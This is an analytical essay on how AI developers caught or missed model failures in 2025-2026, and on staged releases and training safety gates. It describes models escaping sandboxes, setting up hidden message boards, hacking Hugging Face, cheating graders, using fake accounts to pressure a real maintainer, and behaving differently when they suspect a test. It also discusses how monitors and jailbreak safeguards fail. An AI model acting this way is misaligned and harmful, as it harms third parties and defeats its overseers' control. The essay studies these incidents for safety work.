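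In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse, and the faults were again real. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools closely, noted that the complaints had lasted two months and that the models were not to blame.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, but users disliked the trade-off. Because the tests had correctly shown the direction of the change, this was more a misjudgement of what users wanted than a hidden fault.

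On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to save time and money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

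Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the 26 March bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. Anthropic reversed the first change after 34 days, fixed the second after 15 and withdrew the third after four. More of its staff now have to use the exact version customers get. The company also runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and it will release any change that could lower the model's intelligence only after a waiting period, and then gradually.

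The new tests from September 2025 would have been little help with these faults, because they checked the servers that run the models, and the servers were working properly. But Anthropic could have found some of the 2026 faults without its customers' help. As soon as engineers ran a broader set of tests, they saw a 3 per cent drop from the instruction about short answers. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code it needed, it found the bug, while its predecessor did not. Finding these faults earlier would have been harder, though, because the engineers would not have known there was something to find, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug.

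### A long-running model in staff use

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Before the public had access, staff encountered a fault that the release tests had missed. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction.

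OpenAI noticed this because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. The company didn't say in its 20 July account when it paused staff access, but it had restored limited access several weeks before publication.

The failures showed that both the safeguards and the tests were built for shorter tasks. Many safety controls check one action at a time, so they can allow every step in a sequence whose outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole sequence and can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions. Alongside the new tests, the company trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks.

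Limited use kept the harm small, but it didn't keep everything inside the company. The model posted a method to a public contest for training a small language model quickly, and at least six later record entries credited that method. One of those entries came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing. Posting the method was harmless, and perhaps even useful, but posting confidential data would have been harmful.

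### What real use taught, and who paid for it

These cases support OpenAI's view that developers need to learn from real use. Users found faults that several layers of checking had missed, and Anthropic says their reports let it identify and fix the problems in Claude Code. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also conclude that testing has limits, pointing to models that recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them.

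Neither cause appears in the published explanations of the four public failures. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on a measure that rewarded it. An update at xAI restored old instructions. Anthropic's staff often used different software from its customers. So the gap between tests and use would remain even if no model ever recognised a test, though developers can narrow it with ordinary engineering. The long-running model is closer to what worries Bengio and colleagues, because its greater persistence led to behaviour that earlier tests weren't designed to find.

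A less favourable reading is that companies learned these lessons from failures that harmed other people. ChatGPT's users hadn't agreed to test a more flattering model, and OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Some users may have acted on the model's bad advice before OpenAI restored the old version. People on X saw Grok's posts whether or not they used it. Anthropic's customers paid for weeks of worse answers, and the Claude Code bug probably also made some of them reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic later reset those limits for all subscribers, which partly compensated them.

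This objection is strongest where the developer could have found the fault more easily before release. That is probably true of Grok, and it is true of GPT-4o, because the company knew about the risk and its own testers had warned it. The objection is weaker for the Anthropic bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, because no test team can try every combination of conditions.

Releasing the models in stages would have helped in some of these cases more than others. Grok's fault was so conspicuous that a small trial would have exposed it before it reached everyone on X. The GPT-4o update passed a small trial. A trial of the same size could have revealed the fault if OpenAI had asked people whether the model was too agreeable, or had graded its answers for flattery. Anthropic's trials of changes on a small group also failed to reveal the 2025 faults.

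OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of a correction that came too late for the next model. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. The company examined the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before. The increase didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI looked for the cause only after the habit became much worse with GPT-5.4.

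ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward meant to give the model a "nerdy" personality, which users could choose. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, so a nerdy answer contained, on average, roughly 80 times as many as other answers. Training had also spread the habit to answers in other styles. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

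Bengio and colleagues call a broader version of this timing problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma was mild for sycophancy because the evidence appeared within days and OpenAI could restore the old model.

### Why published failures are a poor sample

People learn only about failures that somebody notices and publishes, and some kinds of fault are more likely than others to be noticed or published. A count of cases like these is therefore not enough to show that checks before release don't work.

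Suppose a group of models has 20 conspicuous faults and 100 subtle ones. If users notice 90 per cent of the conspicuous faults and 5 per cent of the subtle ones, they will report 18 conspicuous faults and five subtle ones. Someone reading the reports would think that nearly four in five faults are conspicuous, when the true share is one in six. Such reports also give a misleading impression of how quickly faults are corrected. xAI switched Grok off within a day because its posts were shocking, but nobody knows how long unnoticed faults have existed.

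Sometimes even the developer discovers failures late. In October 2026, OpenAI listed 19 incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In July, OpenAI had written that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model. The later list shows how much can be missing from a company's own records when it makes such a statement, though it doesn't contradict the July statement, since the incidents may involve other models.

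Failures that appear in use may also go unpublished. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept a history of its edits, but many systems keep no comparable record that outsiders can examine. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events.

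Public databases don't remove this bias, because many of them draw on news coverage. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, bases its classification on a press article. A fault that no journalist writes about won't appear there. According to the entry, OpenAI had also warned of potential risks beforehand, so the checks haven't always missed the problems that appear in use, and developers sometimes release a model despite knowing about a risk.

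If a test reveals a fault and the developer retrains the model, the public usually hears nothing. A company that stops 95 faults out of 100 and one that stops five out of ten will each have five public failures, although the first company's checks are far better. Successful checks do occasionally become public, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase quoted by CBS News.

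Companies also differ in how much detail they give in these accounts. In its first report on GPT-4o, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and it disclosed only in the second that expert testers had been uneasy. Anthropic published dates and percentages that make its mistakes easy to criticise, while xAI published a shorter explanation with much less detail to criticise. A company that investigates its failures thoroughly may therefore look less careful than one that doesn't.

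Large totals can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But the total includes unsuccessful attempts and tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave, and most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Totals also depend on the number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test that it couldn't complete any other way. At that rate, the same model would produce 3,000 incidents in 200,000 runs but only 30 in 2,000. To judge the checks from such figures, outsiders would need to know how many runs and conversations each company examined, and how many faults it found at each stage before release and after it.

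## Risks that arise before public release

People discovered the faults in GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code after release, so better checks at release might have caught them. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved at an earlier stage, when only staff could use it. In 2026, more serious incidents happened while developers and outside testers were still running tests, so checks at public release could not have prevented them.

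### METR's case for earlier gates

Before these incidents, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had already argued that a check at release can come too late. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, compares AI with ordinary products. A carmaker crash-tests a new car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will use it, and the car is harmless until then. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

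Someone could steal the model's weights, for instance, and run it without any safeguards. Testing the model before release does little to prevent this, because a thief doesn't need to wait for the release. A company can end the risks from public access or staff use by ending that access or use, but stopping training does little to prevent theft because the weights still exist. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than use.

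A company's employees could misuse an unreleased model for their own ends while few people outside the company know it exists. A model with aims that nobody intended could sabotage research, copy its weights to computers the company doesn't control, or persuade people to help it. METR notes that such behavior could begin during training.

METR accepts that tests before release are probably necessary, since they can prevent a lot of misuse by customers. But it also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It asks them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, monitor internal use, publish their policies and protect whistleblowers. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone applies their results.

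When METR wrote this, its case rested almost entirely on reasoning. Events in 2026 provided evidence for part of it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI had not allowed the models to use the internet or communicate with one another in many of the training environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found ways to do both and used an internal system as a message board.

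On 4 July the models' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the system, which wiped the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the models had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

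Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff linked its models to the intrusion the next day.

The models attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Most had already found an answer by cheating, but they kept going on the mistaken assumption that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Continuing the attack therefore gained them nothing.

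The incident supports METR's argument about unwanted actions by models. The model mainly responsible was never going to be released to the public, so no release check would have applied to it. The incident also provides some evidence about theft, because a skilled human intruder might have been able to exploit the same weaknesses. No employee misused a model, so METR's argument about employee misuse still rests on reasoning.

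METR proposes earlier testing as a remedy, but testing can also cause harm, as it did here. OpenAI runs such tests with reduced safeguards to see a model's full ability, so safeguards are weakest when the company knows least about the model.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by treating safeguards that restrain the model's behaviour separately from those that contain its effects. They may need to remove trained refusals to measure the model's skill at hacking, but they can still monitor it and keep it disconnected from important systems.

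OpenAI's investigation suggests that better containment would have made a large difference. The company already had monitors that read a model's reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

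The choice of tasks also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed on the message board during the incident. Very hard tasks help find the limit of a model's ability, but a model that rarely gives up may break rules when a task is impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop.

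In late May, well before the attack, an internal OpenAI team saw a model using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. The decision to restart the tests after the outage was in effect a checkpoint, and the people who made it lacked the most important evidence. Adding earlier checkpoints won't help much unless such warnings reach the people who decide whether to proceed.

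Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore checks OpenAI's account of the attack, but not how the company handled the warnings in May or why it took until 19 July to notice.

### When outside testers lose control

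The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July with Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's model for vetted users. The institute had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found ten in which a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

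In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes that the model caused no real-world harm but still treats the incident as serious. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment.

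Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 (21 per cent) in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This behaviour was common enough to find without millions of tests. Someone watching just ten runs as they happened would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, so the institute needed live monitoring more than a larger test.

Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, so a misunderstanding about whether the target was real does not fully explain its behaviour. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asked for the model's opinion would have missed the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it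 is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

The institute accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and points out that the test conditions were unlike commercial use. This is only partly reassuring, because approved customers also get Mythos 5 without the filters built into the public model, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute is adding live monitoring and finer control over what a model can reach on the network. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it had missed.

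A simpler mistake caused four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may think it is attacking an imaginary company, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad intentions than the replays of the UK test. But they are equally good evidence that what testers tell a model won't reliably keep it away from real systems.

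These incidents show that more outside testing also brings more risk. Independent testers can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to report, but each new group also runs a powerful model with its safeguards switched off. The UK institute now argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. A company could require this of testers and check their environment before giving them access to the model.

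### How OpenAI moved its gates earlier

OpenAI paused some of its work in response to the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had played no part in the incident. It therefore paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

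OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The pauses differed in scope and in the conditions for resuming work.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Condition for resuming |
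|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | A more secure environment for each kind of work |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks, on the latest models it meant to release | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Compliance with those rules |
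| By mid-August, with no end date | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | More evidence of alignment |
| September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Working fixes, further attempts to break them, and confidence in the added safeguards |

Security conditions are the easiest to apply because engineers can check whether a system is cut off from the internet. The condition for the largest run addresses the more important uncertainty but is much harder to verify.

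OpenAI also widened its monitoring. The monitoring had focused on staff use and the most advanced training runs, which the company considered the riskiest work. The Hugging Face attack came from tests that this monitoring did not cover. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test, and whenever Astra uses tools.

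September's escape showed both the value and the limits of these changes. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, whereas in July OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run by hand only two and a half hours later. This gate did lead OpenAI to abandon that model's training and start again with better alignment training.

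The same week, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, hours after revealing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

Mowshowitz, who reviewed the August measures before the September escape, gave OpenAI credit for accepting real delays. But he argued that monitoring is only a second line of defence, and that the company should not build its safety work around whatever would have stopped the last incident. He quoted an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who warned that monitoring software sometimes goes down and that people stop reading alerts after too many false alarms. The September shutdown failure was a similarly ordinary problem.

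Mowshowitz also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens if a monitor catches a model hacking during training and the company stops that attempt but lets the training continue. The remaining attempts will include those the monitor missed, so training may reward the model for avoiding detection. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had details to work out. OpenAI could avoid some of the danger by pausing the whole run and finding the cause, as it did in September, but it would make little progress if it did this after every alert.

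Some observers saw the pauses as self-interest. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that no company wants to train models that break into its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. If that is right, companies will pause when a model causes them obvious trouble, but they have less reason to pause for a danger that mainly threatens other people or that nobody has seen yet.

### Safety cases for training

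On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for a more regular safety check. Before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the company wants a written argument that the run is safe. It regards the guidelines as an early step towards full safety cases.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing summarises what the argument must cover. The training team must show how it will keep the model from learning unwanted behaviour, and how it will contain and monitor the model. For example, it should use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. It should also keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

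Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to the report. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run must pause automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety argument, that must also trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

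On paper, the new guidelines are stricter than OpenAI's review process for public release. Under the guidelines, one worried reviewer can stop a training run, while OpenAI's internal panel for public release only advises the chief executive. The dissenting report is also a sensible guard against the kind of assumption that undermined the Nimrod safety case.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and anyone who uses one may have to criticise a project on which colleagues' bonuses or reputations depend. OpenAI plans to make the leaders of a run directly responsible for its safety argument and to count this in their performance reviews, which should help. The company's board-level safety committee and auditors would also get access. Whether the process works will depend on how often someone uses a veto, and outsiders would know this only if OpenAI published those decisions.

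A safety case for training addresses only some of METR's concerns and is best suited to unwanted action by the model. Containment and the tighter protection of weights that OpenAI announced in August make theft harder. Misuse by employees gets much less attention, although tamper-proof records of internal use would make it harder to hide.

### Shared limits on capability

A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic argued the result could be "a world that is less safe". OpenAI paused only for limited periods and released Astra in early September, so its pauses are poor evidence of how far a long pause would set a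 company back.

In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers adopt the same safety checks. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the companies would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as people became more confident in safety and as human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman want the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but they do not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

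Any such limit requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. It has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so a developer could see a limit approaching during training.

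The main weakness of perplexity is that it measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to what the model can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and most of OpenAI's 2026 pauses concerned reinforcement learning. Perplexity also depends on the text used and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test before comparing figures.

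Computing power is easier to check, but developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A limit on individual training runs, like California's threshold, could therefore miss some of the models it was meant to catch. A limit on a company's total computing power might slow progress more reliably, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Agreements between companies also create legal and political problems. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever their reasons. Governments could solve this by setting the limits themselves. Lehane has called for international standards on when development should slow or stop, and OpenAI promises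 concrete proposals on pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that if companies restrict only public release and not earlier work, the restrictions may do harm. Its author tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

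Risks could arise before public release if a company uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful aims, it could pass them on. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to hide its aims or influence the release decision, and competition would create strong pressure to release it. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a check at public release would do little good. A model takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence. Within months the company and the government defer to the superintelligence, although it doesn't kill people until years later.

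Delay also means the public knows less about what AI can do. If a company finishes a new model every four months and waits four months before releasing each one, the public is one model behind. If internal models speed up research until the company finishes one every month, the same wait puts the public four models behind. Staff and a few officials would be making decisions about systems that almost nobody else had seen. The author adds that early release spreads power more widely, gives outside safety researchers better models to study, and helps society adapt. Limited release to selected partners, in this view, loses most of these benefits.

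The author concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack is less dangerous if criminals can't use it. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also learn from public models. In the longer term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful. The essay also describes a strategy in which defenders always have better models than the public. This would take discipline and cost a lot of money, and society could be badly prepared if the public models later caught up all at once.

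The author also concedes a point that damages the argument more: public release speeds up AI development generally, because other companies can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since a policy meant to give society more time to adapt could leave it with less. Safeguards that stop customers from using a model for advanced AI research might reduce the problem.

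The public could also get much of its knowledge about AI from disclosure. METR's proposals would require companies to tell people about dangerous capabilities and internal safeguards without giving everyone the model. People learned a lot about what AI can do from the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI never released the model responsible. Disclosure avoids giving dangerous abilities to criminals, but it is a weaker substitute for release when a company controls what it publishes, and users often find abilities that the developer didn't know about.

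The argument fits some of the evidence from 2026 well. The most serious incidents involving OpenAI's models happened during training and testing, so withholding the models from the public would not have stopped them, but neither would releasing them sooner. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the author thinks the best policy would be to release them to the public before using them internally for that research. This would give up the chance to find faults while only a small number of monitored staff are using the model, which is how Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview. The author acknowledges that internal use can help a company assess alignment, but would prefer it to start with work less sensitive than AI research.

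The strength of this argument depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was not yet developing successive generations of AI by itself, though agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. As models do more of this work, a company's private lead can grow more during a delay, and a gate on internal research becomes more useful. For now, a delay of a few weeks to repair vulnerable software can still be worthwhile, especially if the company restricts its own use of the model for AI research during that time.

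## Releases that were staged, restricted or cancelled

Since 2019, developers have released some models in stages, limited others to selected users and cancelled at least one release. Each time, they accepted a delay to get evidence about the model, improve safeguards or give other people time to prepare. We can check how far they achieved these aims.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, but longer texts often became nonsensical. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August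 and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November. OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration at the start, and later gave some research partners the larger versions before releasing them publicly.

Nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI used each smaller version to learn about the next larger one. It wanted to know how convincing people found the text, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already released.

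OpenAI's follow-up reports in August and November gave partial answers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the full version, so in this case a measurement from the staged release influenced the next decision. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

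The company also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the text generated by the full version. If it were equally good at recognising human writing, and one post in 100 were machine-written, only about 16 per cent of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. A website therefore couldn't safely delete posts based on the detector alone.

OpenAI hadn't announced what credibility score or detection rate would lead it to withhold the full model. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The delay also protected people less after two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Researchers without a partnership had to wait nearly nine months to study OpenAI's original.

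Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI later partly agreed with the critics. In a 2025 post on safety and alignment, it attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

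Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release of GPT-2, disputed this history. He said none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden jump. In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step.

The 2019 record mostly supports him. OpenAI's stated worries were about fake news and spam, which don't depend on how AGI arrives, and its follow-up reports did share lessons. Some of his colleagues may have had other, unwritten motives. The dispute matters because developers can drop the caution if it came from a mistaken theory, but if it was a reasonable response to uncertainty about misuse, the same reasoning applies to every new model whose misuse is uncertain.

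### Claude Mythos and a head start for defenders

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time and to learn about the model. Only its staff used the model for the first six weeks, from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company opened it to partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

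The practical question in the partners' stage was whether defenders could find and repair serious flaws before attackers had a comparable model. They found many, and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* puts the number of vulnerabilities that Mythos exposed in the tens of thousands. One of the first that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

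The number of flaws repaired is a better measure of the benefit than the number found. Mozilla reported in April that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in a version released two months before. But Mozilla has a large and experienced security team. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the company had found.

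The value of a nine-week head start depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repaired half of the remaining flaws every six weeks, 35 per cent would still be open after nine weeks, compared with 79 per cent if halving the number took six months. Security researchers customarily give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Nine weeks is only 63 days, and users still have to install the fix once it is ready.

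To meet its condition for wider access, Anthropic also needed to know whether it could stop the public from misusing such a model. The partners' work could reveal little about this, because they were allowed to do what the safeguards were meant to block. So in the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own testers, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

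Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers usually gets only those requests through. As a result, ordinary users have more legitimate requests refused, and many complained. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which some customers disliked.

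*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project essay, warns against a growing gap between internal and public models. It argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, on the grounds that the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be right, but Anthropic was mainly trying to prevent cyberattacks, which can do great harm without being a global catastrophe.

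### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

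The government's letter didn't specify its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

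Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic asked eight models to write the exploit, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that served as auditor in AuditBench. This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers hadn't unlocked an ability unique to Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what else their method could have unlocked, because a method that works on easy flaws may also work on hard ones. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, though anyone with the Amazon report and access to the older models could repeat it.

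The government could reasonably have wanted a reversible suspension of access while it investigated, because a cyberattack may do irreversible damage. But it withdrew the model from every user, including defenders, over one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. Applying the same standard consistently would stop nearly all new releases.

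On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while other partners, including those abroad, had to wait. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called "a fragile truce".

Before the reopening, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had also tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the evidence supports the reopening better than it supports the original order.

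The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. It blocks one known technique 99 per cent of the time, but that is little evidence of how well it blocks techniques nobody has reported, so users get more interruptions in exchange for a rather narrow improvement.

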